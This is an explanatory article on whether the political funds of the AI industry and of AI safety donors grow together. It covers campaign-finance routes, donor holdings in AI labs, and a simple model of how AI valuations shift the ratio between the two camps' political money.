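# Do the political funds of the AI industry and of AI safety donors grow together as AI advances?

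## The two sides and how their money reaches politics

Two rival camps in the United States raise money to shape the rules for artificial intelligence. The industry side funds candidates who favour light federal rules, and it opposes stricter rules in the states. The safety side funds candidates who want stronger rules for advanced AI. Many of the largest donors in both camps owe their wealth to AI companies, so a rise in the value of those companies could increase both camps' political funds (the money each has raised or holds and can legally spend on politics). It is less clear whether the two funds grow at the same pace, or what happens to each if AI progress stalls or the market crashes.

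The AI safety network had much less money than Leading the Future, the main industry network, in February 2026, but it had spent a similar amount or slightly more by the November midterm elections. In February, Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, compared the $125 million behind Leading the Future with a $20 million gift that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just made to the rival Public First Action. This overstated the gap because it compared a whole fund with a single gift. Public First Action reportedly had nearly $50 million in all by the end of that month, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. By the midterms, Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

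### The groups and what they want

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker of election filings, also lists Building the Future, a committee for candidates who support data centres, which began advertising only in mid-October 2026. A non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, pays for ads that promote the industry's legislative agenda, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The network's money comes mainly from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

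The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it aims to support policymakers who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In practice this means one federal law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, had earlier supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House passed the ban, but the Senate rejected it.

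The AI industry's model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method: build a very large fund, punish candidates who want unwelcome rules, and reward friendly ones in both parties. The ads need not mention the industry. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold) describes the first two ads that Leading the Future released. One supported a Texas Republican and never mentioned AI directly. The other attacked Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, for wanting to regulate AI at the state level.

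Meta runs its own committees, mostly for state contests. The American Technology Excellence Project works with both parties to oppose state AI bills that Meta considers onerous. Forge the Future supports Republicans, Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats, and another committee focuses on California races.

On the safety side, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action. The non-profit is behind three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for candidates of either party. It wants safety rules, more transparency from AI companies and stronger oversight. Carson presents the money as protection for politicians who might otherwise fear Leading the Future. He promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected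 official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

Guardrails Alliance is smaller and newer. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with about $5 million from tech employees, labour unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It calls itself "not anti-technology" and asks for rules and accountability, including for data centres (Holzman, *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*). Its first general-election ads cost $1.2 million and opposed two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

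The policy gap between the two main networks is narrower than their ads suggest. They disagree mainly about how strict AI rules should be and who should write them, and much less about whether to have any. Both accept some safeguards, such as protections for children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Carson told CNBC that he could accept preemption if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that his group opposes state laws as such, and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act. Bores co-wrote that act, and Governor Kathy Hochul then got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but still spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.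 Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### How a donation reaches a campaign

American law treats a political dollar differently depending on who receives it.

| Recipient | Limit on one donor's gift | What it may do in elections | Must it publicly name its donors? |
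|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign ("hard money") | A few thousand dollars per election | Anything a campaign does | Yes, above a small threshold |
| Super PAC | None | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | Some election work, as long as this is not its primary activity; it may also lobby | No |
| Charity (501(c)(3)) | None | Nothing for or against a candidate | Generally no |

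Individuals, unions and corporations may all give to a super PAC, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, so a few very rich donors can fund an entire network. Hard money, which goes directly to candidates in legally limited amounts, buys more advertising per dollar in the last 60 days before an election. During that period, candidates qualify by law for a broadcaster's lowest advertising rates, while super PACs pay the market price, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump-aligned groups are pouring money into the midterm races*. A thousand lab employees who each give a candidate the legal maximum therefore buy more airtime than a super PAC could with the same total.

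Most public knowledge of these flows comes from the reports that campaigns and super PACs file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which list each large donor with a date, an amount and an employer. But when a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the group and not the people behind it. For example, Citation Needed's *Public First* shows $1 million arriving in February 2026 from "Public First Action Inc.", but not whose money it was. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects to this practice. It argues that secrecy does little harm when a 501(c)(4) group holds educational events or commissions polls, but more when the group funds committees that would otherwise have to disclose their donors.

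The totals are also easy to misread. Leading the Future announced that it had raised more than $125 million, but Axios found that its filings for 2025 show $50.1 million. An announced total can include pledges that have not been paid and may never be. Brockman, for example, later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Transfers within a network can also inflate totals taken from the filings. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the receipts of all three committees counts $20 million twice. Employer labels can mislead too. The tracker lists about $3.15 million for Public First under "Anthropic PBC", but all of it came from personal gifts by six people who work there.

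Charitable money can't take any of these routes to a candidate. Gifts to charities are tax-deductible, and in return federal law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates. A charity that breaks this rule can lose its tax exemption. The ban also covers private foundations and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. Charitable money can pay for research on AI policy, and public charities may do limited lobbying. But a donor who has moved shares into a foundation cannot take them back to spend on an election, so two people with equal fortunes can have very different amounts available for politics.

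### Valuation, paper wealth and cash

Many potential donors hold lab equity, meaning shares or options in a company that develops frontier AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. News reports about these companies usually give a valuation, which is the price per share that investors last paid multiplied by the number of shares, not a sum that anyone has paid.

Suppose investors pay $1 billion for new shares that make up 1 percent of a private lab. The lab is then valued at $100 billion, although only $1 billion has changed hands. An employee who owns 0.01 percent has $10 million of paper wealth, but can't give any of it to a super PAC as cash until there is a permitted way to sell. Private companies usually limit sales to occasional, capped offers. If the lab lets staff sell a fifth of their shares, this employee receives $2 million, or $1.4 million after tax at 30 percent. If the valuation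 doubles a month later, the remaining shares rise from $8 million to $16 million on paper, but the employee still has only $1.4 million in cash from the sale.

Holders of options must first pay a fixed price to turn them into shares. A stock-market listing makes selling much easier, though employees often have to wait some months after the listing before they can sell. A jump in AI valuations can therefore take a year or more to reach political funds, and it may not reach both sides at the same time. An investor with older wealth in cash or listed shares can give immediately.

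Whether the two sides' funds grow together affects when a donor who holds AI shares and wants stronger AI rules should give. The shares pay most if AI advances quickly, which may also be when good rules matter most. This is the case for mission hedging (holding assets that pay most in the worlds where a cause needs money most). But the same advance also enriches the donor's opponents. If each side has $60 million today and $120 million in a boom, the safety side has twice the money but no greater advantage over the industry side. The same shares might have bought more influence if the donor had spent early, before the industry side's money arrived. The resource ratio, which is the safety side's political money divided by the industry side's, is therefore the figure to watch, rather than the size of the donor's own portfolio.

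### The narrow count and the broad count

The ratio depends heavily on whose money is counted. The narrow count covers only the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, with their affiliates. Its advantage is that nearly all of this money is meant to influence AI policy. It leaves out Meta's committees, Guardrails Alliance and any money that lab employees give directly to candidates.

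The broad count covers all political giving by donors whose wealth comes largely from AI, whatever the stated cause. Someone might prefer it because the narrow count misses gifts like the Brockmans'. They gave $25 million in 2025 to President Trump's political operation, according to Pigman, and Trump's administration has pressed for light regulation and tried to stop state AI laws. The weakness of the broad count is that it depends on judgements about where a fortune came from. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together. He owns an AI developer but made his fortune largely through Tesla and SpaceX, and the decision about how to classify him affects the total more than everything else in it. Meta is also hard to classify because it spends heavily on AI but earns most of its revenue from advertising.

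Anthropic is hard to place under either count. It competes with OpenAI in selling frontier models and gains when AI companies gain, yet it supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The company said it gave because "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning it wants rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself.

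The two sides are defined by the rules their money supports, so Anthropic belongs on the safety side even if Sacks is right about its motives. Its motives still matter for predicting what it will do next, because a company that funds a cause for commercial advantage may stop once it has the law it wanted. Sledge reported that Anthropic barred its gift from being spent on elections. The gift can pay for public education about AI policy but not for an ad that asks people to vote for a candidate, so Public First can spend considerably less on campaigns than it has raised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

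## From AI progress to political money, step by step

AI progress can increase a donor's political giving through a chain of events. Better AI leads investors to expect larger profits from AI companies, so the companies become more valuable and their shareholders get richer. Some shareholders then sell part of their holdings, and some of those sellers give part of the proceeds to political groups.

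AI progress can fail to lead to political money at any step. An AI model can improve greatly while its developer loses value, perhaps because a competitor offers something similar for less. Shareholders can gain a fortune on paper but not be allowed to sell their shares. Someone with plenty of cash may have no interest in politics.

Progress can also change political giving without making anyone richer. A lab employee who finds a new model alarming might double her donations in a year when her stock doesn't change in value. An executive might do the same because a state bill threatens his company. Both would be giving a larger share of the same wealth. So it helps to separate changes in donors' wealth from changes in the share they give.

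### Why progress alone may not raise share prices

Investors pay for a company's future profits, so today's share price already reflects the progress they expect. The price should jump only when progress is faster than expected, and drop when it is slower.

Suppose a lab will be worth $1,500 billion next year if AI advances quickly and $500 billion if it advances slowly. If investors think the two outcomes equally likely, they will value the lab at about $1,000 billion today. Fast progress then raises its value by 50 percent, and slow progress halves it. If investors are instead 90 percent sure of fast progress, they will value the lab at $1,400 billion today. Fast progress then raises its value by only 7 percent, while slow progress lowers it by 64 percent.

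A donor who correctly predicts rapid AI progress therefore can't conclude that AI fortunes will grow rapidly, because that also requires other investors to have expected less progress. When investors are already very optimistic, AI can improve quickly while AI fortunes barely grow, and those fortunes can shrink if progress is good but slower than investors expected.

The example leaves out some complications. Investors want a return for waiting and for taking risks, so share prices tend to rise over time even without unexpected good news. Prices also respond to interest rates, competition and regulation. A strict AI law could reduce the wealth of donors on both sides, including those who campaigned for it.

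Timing is also harder to establish for private labs. A listed company's share price changes every trading day, but a private lab usually gets a new valuation only when it raises money or arranges a share sale. A valuation announced in spring may reflect a breakthrough that investors learned about the previous autumn. If political donations rise soon after the announcement, it is hard to tell whether donors were responding to the valuation, the breakthrough, or neither.

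### Three meanings of "moving together"

Saying that the two sides' funds move together can mean that both rise, that both rise at the same rate, or that both rise because of AI progress. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose each side has $60 million in one election. By the next, the safety side has $90 million and the industry side has $120 million. Both funds have risen, but the resource ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.75.

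Two funds can also grow at the same rate for reasons unrelated to AI share prices. Donations usually increase as an election approaches, and one side's spending can provoke the other's. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future's part in defeating Alex Bores mobilised AI safety advocates. Donations made in response to a defeat are weak evidence that the donors' shares have gone up.

How a crash in AI share prices would affect the two funds depends on why they grow together. If share prices drive both funds, a crash should shrink both. If each side mainly reacts to the other, both funds could keep growing as long as the donors had cash.

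### A formula for the resource ratio

Each side's political money depends on its donors' wealth and on their conversion rate, which is the share of that wealth that becomes political money in one election cycle:

political money = conversion rate × wealth

Wealth in turn depends on the donors' exposure to AI. Exposure is the percentage by which a donor's wealth changes when the value of AI companies changes by one percent. Someone who owns nothing but AI shares has an exposure of 1. Someone with half their money in AI shares and half in cash has an exposure of 0.5. Stock options or borrowed money can push exposure above 1. If exposure stays constant, then:

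wealth is proportional to (value of AI companies)^exposure

To get the resource ratio, divide the safety side's money by the industry side's. Dividing two powers of the same number means subtracting the exponents, so:

resource ratio is proportional to (safety conversion rate ÷ industry conversion rate) × (value of AI companies)^(safety exposure − industry exposure)

If both sides have the same exposure, the last exponent is zero and AI values drop out of the ratio, so the ratio changes only if conversion rates change. If the safety side has the higher exposure, the ratio rises in a boom and falls in a crash.

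An illustrative case has an exposure of 0.9 for the safety side and 0.5 for the industry side. With constant conversion rates, the ratio grows by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32, if AI values double. If they halve, it shrinks by the same factor, or about 24 percent. The table starts each side with $60 million and also varies the conversion rates.

| What happens | Safety side | Industry side | Resource ratio | Change in ratio |
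|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 million | $60 million | 1.00 | none |
| AI values double | $112 million | $85 million | 1.32 | +32% |
| AI values halve | $32 million | $42 million | 0.76 | −24% |
| AI values double and safety donors halve their conversion rate | $56 million | $85 million | 0.66 | −34% |
| AI values halve and industry donors halve their conversion rate | $32 million | $21 million | 1.52 | +52% |

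In the last two rows, the change in conversion rate outweighs the change in AI values and reverses the direction of the ratio. If the safety side's conversion rate halved, AI values would have to rise to almost six times their starting level to make up for it. A donor can halve a conversion rate with one decision. OpenAI's Greg Brockman halved what Leading the Future could expect from him, whatever his shares were worth, when he withdrew a second gift that would have matched his first.

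The assumption of constant exposure works less well for very large changes. If a donor starts with half their money in AI shares and never trades, their exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when AI values double. With the same starting exposures as before, if neither side trades, a doubling of AI values raises the ratio by 27 percent, instead of the 32 percent the formula gives, and a halving lowers it by 27 percent, instead of 24 percent. If AI values rise tenfold, the formula multiplies the ratio by 2.5, but without trading it would be multiplied by only about 1.65. Without trading, the ratio could never exceed 1.8 times its starting level, because nearly all of both sides' wealth would be in AI as AI values keep rising.

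The formula also treats AI companies as one block, although the two sides own shares in different companies. If Anthropic won customers from OpenAI, safety donors could get richer and some industry donors poorer even if the industry's total value stayed the same.

### Do richer donors give more?

A constant conversion rate means that a donor whose wealth doubles also doubles their political giving. Economists call this a wealth elasticity of giving of 1, meaning that each one percent increase in wealth brings a one percent increase in donations. An elasticity of zero would mean that giving doesn't change with wealth.

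The closest evidence comes from the Forbes 400, an annual list of the richest Americans. In *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, Bonica and Rosenthal tracked the political donations of people on the list from 1982 to 2014 and found that giving rose in direct proportion to wealth, which supports a constant conversion rate. By 2012, Bonica had recorded $460 million in donations from 377 of the 400, according to The Monkey Cage's *More on the Politics of the Super-Rich* (2012). That is an average of about $1.2 million per donor.

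But Republican donors responded much more strongly than Democratic donors to gains and losses in their wealth. Democratic donors usually did not give more when they became richer.

A difference of this kind could reverse the worked example. We can include it by multiplying each side's exposure by its donors' elasticity of giving. If industry donors have an elasticity of 1 and safety donors only 0.3, a one percent rise in AI values adds 0.5 percent to the industry side's money but only 0.27 percent to the safety side's. If AI values double, the resource ratio falls by about 15 percent, even though safety donors' wealth has grown faster. With these exposures, the safety side's money grows faster than the industry side's in a boom only if safety donors' elasticity is above 0.56.

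It is unclear whether the two AI camps resemble the two parties in this respect. The industry side's largest donors lean Republican. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. But Public First supports candidates from both parties, and someone who gives because of AI risk may not behave like a typical Democratic donor. Bonica and Rosenthal's data also end years before the AI boom.

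Another weakness of studies like this one is that wealth and giving can rise together because something else causes both, such as a strong economy in a year with an exciting election. In *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions*, Larcinese and Parmigiani (2026) addressed this by studying the 1986 tax reform, which suddenly changed people's disposable income. It cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent (Larcinese and Parmigiani, *The Vicious Spiral of Political and Economic Inequality*). They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in giving in neighbourhoods that gained a lot from the reform with the change in those that gained less. A nationwide event, such as an exciting election, should affect both groups and so largely cancel out.

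They found that the tax cut caused a spike in donations, mostly from people with the highest incomes, and that both parties benefited about equally. This is better evidence than Bonica and Rosenthal's that extra money causes extra giving, and it casts doubt on whether the gap between the parties applies more widely. But a tax cut puts cash in people's bank accounts, so it can't show what donors do when their shares double on paper and they cannot sell them.

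An earlier version of the study, *Income inequality and campaign contributions*, found that the entire increase came from people who had not given before. If AI wealth works the same way, a share sale that gives cash to a thousand employees could have a different effect from an equal gain for one billionaire who already donates. Many of the employees might be deciding for the first time whether to give, so their camp's conversion rate could rise even if its established donors didn't change their habits.

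Evidence from campaign spending as a whole is less precise. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) compared spending within each state across governors' races from 1976 to 2000. When income per person rose by 1 percent, campaign spending per person rose by about 1.17 percent (an elasticity of 1.17), but the data fit elasticities from about 0.2 to 2.2. For House of Representatives races during the 1990s, the paper found an elasticity of only 0.43.

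If the lower figure applied to both AI camps, a doubling of AI values would raise the resource ratio by only 13 percent with the exposures from the example, because neither side would turn much of its new wealth into political money. But both estimates relate the income of a state or district to the money that candidates there spent. Much of that money may have come from elsewhere, so the estimates are at best a rough guide to how one rich person responds to a rise in AI shares.

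### What else changes the conversion rate

Ansolabehere and his colleagues tried to explain why companies and rich people spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. The economist Gordon Tullock had posed this puzzle in 1972. Sugar producers, for example, gave $192,000 in 1985, and their industry kept a subsidy worth about $1.1 billion a year. If donations reliably bought such results, many more companies should have donated, and in far larger amounts.

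Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people give to politics for roughly the same reasons they give to charity. They care about the cause, they enjoy taking part, or a friend asks them. On this view, giving depends mainly on income. In the governors' races, the size of the state's budget had no detectable effect on campaign spending once the researchers accounted for income. If donations were investments in policy, they should have grown with the amount at stake.

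That finding may not carry over to AI. The 2003 study described 21 million people giving an average of about $115 each, whereas a few very rich donors who want a particular law fund most of Leading the Future. If they see their gifts as an investment, AI progress could raise their conversion rate directly, because it makes the rules more valuable to them. Safety donors' rate could rise too, since they may see the dangers as more urgent. Larcinese and Parmigiani found no sign of a strategic motive behind the donations that followed the 1986 tax cut, and thought shared social circles explained them better. But in the 2026 version of their study, members of Congress who had voted for the tax cut gained more from it than those who had voted against. That fits the idea that donors reward politicians who help them, although those members may also have had richer supporters to begin with.

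Spending also depends heavily on how close a race is. In the 1990s, candidates in House races with a margin under 5 percentage points spent about $1.35 million in total, compared with about $400,000 in races with a margin above 30 points. An AI camp could therefore raise much more in one election than in another simply because it had more close races to fight.

Donors also respond to who is running, so wealthy Americans as a group can give a candidate more or less without becoming richer or poorer. *Plutopopulism* (Kates, Manning and colleagues, 2025) matched property values with voter files and donation records for 108 million Americans between 2012 and 2020. In 2016, wealthy people gave Donald Trump far less than they gave other presidential candidates of that decade. By some measures, he had regained ground with them by 2020.

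Legal changes can have an even greater effect. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and a related lower-court ruling made super PACs possible. In *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) examined more than 46 million donations from the 2004 to 2018 election cycles. The top 1 percent of donors supplied an average of 7.4 percent of political spending before the rulings and 22.7 percent in 2018. Among the top 0.1 percent, the average donor's total per cycle rose from about $98,000 to about $611,000.

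Growth in wealth alone is unlikely to explain this sixfold increase. The rulings may not fully explain it either, because the two periods also differed in other ways. Bonica and Rosenthal noted that the richest donors' share of contributions was rising well before 2010, and called legal changes "at best a partial explanation".

Even after this increase, the very rich give only a tiny part of what they own. The 100 wealthiest Americans supplied 7.5 percent of the money spent in the 2024 cycle, according to the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*. Americans for Tax Fairness (2025), an advocacy group, estimates that Elon Musk alone gave more than $278 million, or nearly 2 percent of all spending. Together, these figures suggest that the richest hundred gave about $1 billion. The country's 902 billionaires held more than $6.7 trillion. Most of these donors could double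 their political giving without cutting back on anything else, so their wealth rarely limits how much they give. If they give in proportion to their wealth, that is a choice they can change.

Companies behave somewhat differently from individuals. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American firms from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied at all, but a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of doing so in the next. In a typical year, firms that had lobbied the year before accounted for 96 percent of lobbying spending. Kerr and his colleagues argue that starting is expensive, because a firm must hire lobbyists, learn the rules and get to know politicians, and that a firm that has already done this has a reason to continue.

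They checked this explanation against a change in immigration law. In 2004, the limit on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply. Firms that already lobbied on other subjects shifted some of their lobbying to the visas. But the change did not lead other firms to start lobbying, even those that relied heavily on H-1B workers.

The result suggests that a political network could outlast the boom that paid for it, because backers who have already hired staff and built up contacts might keep funding it after their shares fall. Higher share prices may do little for a camp that has no organisation ready to receive the money. However, the result is about lobbying, which is not the same as campaign giving, and the 1986 tax cut did bring in new individual donors.

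### Crypto and Musk as test cases

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, offers a rough test of the chain outside AI. Crypto companies supply much of its money, and their wealth depends heavily on crypto prices. If wealth determines political giving, Fairshake should have more to spend after prices rise and less after they fall.

Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $130 million in the 2024 elections. In 2026, Fairshake spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit, more than any other federal super PAC with corporate backing. That is a little over a quarter more than in 2024. Crypto prices moved differently. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, more than doubled in price during 2024. It reached a new peak in October 2025 but ended that year slightly below where it began, then fell sharply in early 2026.

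The chain may still hold even though Fairshake spent more in an election year that began with falling prices. Fairshake began 2025 with more than $100 million that donors had given when crypto was booming, so much of its 2026 spending may have depended on earlier prices. The totals also fit the persistence that Kerr and colleagues found in lobbying, since companies that had built a successful political operation in 2024 kept it going. Spending totals for two elections cannot show how strongly Fairshake's donors respond to a fall in prices. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare each donation with crypto prices in the months before the donor made it.

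Elon Musk's political giving is a test case involving a single fortune. He gave more than $278 million in the 2024 cycle and more than $445 million in 2026, an increase of about 60 percent. Miller and colleagues reported that around half of the 2026 money, roughly $224 million, went to supporting Republicans in Texas.

His wealth grew faster than his giving. In autumn 2024 he was worth around $250 billion and gave about 0.11 percent of it in that election cycle. By October 2025 his wealth had passed $500 billion, so at the same conversion rate he would have given at least $550 million in 2026. The $445 million figure is a minimum, but his conversion rate seems to have fallen somewhat while his political giving still rose, which is consistent with an elasticity between 0 and 1.

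SpaceX, his rocket company, listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026, five months before the election. The total for the whole cycle does not show whether the listing caused the increase, because it does not separate gifts made before June from those made after it. Even a large gift in July would be weak evidence that the listing mattered, since Musk could already raise cash by selling or borrowing against his listed Tesla shares. The value of his SpaceX shares could also have risen long before the first day of trading, because investors knew the listing was coming. And a rise in SpaceX's value might have little to do with AI, since investors also pay for its rockets and satellites.

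Musk is also an unusual donor, and the two elections were very different, since one decided the presidency and the other was a midterm. He and Fairshake stand out because they give so much, so they cannot represent rich people who give little or nothing when their wealth grows. Neither case has an opposing camp with similar assets, so they are evidence about whether funds rise with wealth, but not about whether rival funds rise at the same rate.

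Both donors now have a reason to reconsider how much they give. The Texas Republicans whom Musk supported lost nearly all the statewide races, and the crypto super PAC also had heavy losses. If either donor gives much less in 2028 while their assets hold their value, the conversion rate will have fallen for reasons other than share prices.

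## What the industry's donors hold and why they give

Almost all of Leading the Future's money comes from two sources. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave a combined $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The network's lead committee had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June 2026, so its other donors had given less than $1 million in total.

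Some donor lists make the investors' share look larger than it is. 金融界's *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists $50 million from the firm and a separate $25 million from its two founders. With the Brockmans' gift, that would come to $100 million, but the same report gives a total of $76 million, so the founders' $25 million must already be part of the $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the founders' $25 million appeared in the April 2026 filings.

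How closely the industry side's funds follow AI share prices therefore depends mostly on two fortunes. The Brockmans' fortune comes largely from lab equity, while Andreessen and Horowitz earn theirs from venture capital funds. Meta runs its own committees and funds them from advertising revenue.

### The Brockmans and OpenAI's valuation

Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, so lab equity probably makes up most of his wealth and his exposure is probably close to 1. Any shares he kept from his time as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe would lower that figure a little.

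During the election cycle, investors' valuation of OpenAI rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. In September, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The table shows what this would mean for someone who owned 1 percent of the company. That stake is an example, not an estimate of what Brockman owns.

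| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of a 1 percent stake | $25 million as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $5 billion | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $8.5 billion | 0.29% |
| September 2026 (sought, not agreed) | about $1.4 trillion | $14 billion | 0.18% |

A real stake would grow more slowly than this, because OpenAI issues new shares when it raises money, which makes each old share a smaller part of the company. Still, a shareholder who gave $25 million in October 2025 and kept the same conversion rate would have given as much as $70 million at the valuation OpenAI sought a year later.

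Brockman could also soon be able to sell his shares much more easily. Reuters reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in what could be two of the largest listings ever. If OpenAI lists well before the 2028 elections, its shareholders could have far more cash for politics than they had in 2026.

### Andreessen and Horowitz's mixed portfolio

Andreessen and Horowitz were rich long before the AI boom. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, in the 1990s, and the two men later built and sold a software business. Their firm, often called a16z, has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including the coding tool Cursor and the model-ranking site LM Arena, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also owns shares in OpenAI and has invested heavily in crypto.

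Venture capitalists typically charge their investors a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the money they manage and keep about 20 percent of any profit. A fall in AI shares affects these two sources of income very differently.

Suppose a firm has raised a $10 billion fund whose investments are now worth $15 billion, half of it in AI companies. The firm's management fee brings in about $200 million a year whatever happens to AI shares. Its 20 percent share of the $5 billion profit is worth $1 billion. If AI shares halve, the investments fall to $11.25 billion and the profit to $1.25 billion, so the firm's share of the profit is worth only $250 million. That share falls by 75 percent even though only half the fund was in AI, because the fund's investors get their original $10 billion back before the firm receives any of the profit.

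So a venture capitalist's fee income has an exposure of about zero in the short run, while the exposure of their share of the profit can be above 1. Andreessen and Horowitz's overall exposure depends on how much of their wealth comes from recent AI investments and how much from fees, crypto and older fortunes. A reasonable guess is 0.5, but it could be much higher. The fees would also let them keep giving for some years after a crash, although they would find it harder to raise their next fund.

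### Meta's committees

Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 and $20 million to its California committee that year (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). By the end of the year, the first had spent only about $329,000, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers, and the California committee still had $19.7 million. Meta's two party committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, appear to draw on the same $65 million.

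Meta had previously been cautious about elections and had mostly made small gifts through a corporate committee, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates*. It chose state contests partly because it worried about many different state AI laws, and state races are cheap enough for $65 million to pay for a lot, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

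Advertising pays for most of what Meta does, so a fall in AI shares would not directly reduce the cash it can spend on politics. Its political spending is also tiny for a company of its size. According to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case*, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case in autumn 2026, and an analyst thought even this was unlikely to affect its market value of nearly $2 trillion much. The penalty is almost 400 times what Meta put into its political committees.

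However, AI is making Meta's finances more dependent on the stock market. In October 2026, Meta announced a plan to raise nearly $100 billion by selling new shares, its first such sale since it listed in 2012 (Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*). A company that needs investors' money to build data centres has to care about its share price, and in a crash it might cut political spending to reassure them, even though it could easily afford to continue.

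### Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity

The network's other named backers matter more for their business and political ties than for the amounts they gave. Ron Conway runs SV Angel, which buys early stakes in many start-ups, so his wealth depends on the broader technology industry. Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells AI software, and now runs the venture firm 8VC. Conway supported Kamala Harris in 2024, while Lonsdale gave $1 million to Elon Musk's pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Fortune named both men as supporters when the network launched, which helped the network present itself as bipartisan.

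Perplexity, an AI search start-up, gave $100,000. It sells only AI products, so it is probably as exposed to AI as any lab, but its gift is too small to affect the total much.

The industry side's exposure depends on which donors are counted. If the Brockmans have an exposure of 1 and Andreessen and Horowitz 0.5, the main donors to Leading the Future have an average exposure of about 0.67, weighted by what they gave. If the safety side's exposure is 0.9, as in the earlier example, and conversion rates stay constant, a doubling of AI values raises the resource ratio by about 16 percent. Assuming Meta has zero exposure, including the $40 million it ended up leaving in its committees lowers the industry side's average to about 0.43, and the same doubling raises the ratio by about a third.

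### Brockman, Conway and Meta pull back

These calculations assume that donors keep giving the same share of their wealth, but three backers of the industry side changed their minds in 2026.

Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026, it told the New York Times that it expected the second half by the end of March (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The money had not arrived by the end of June.

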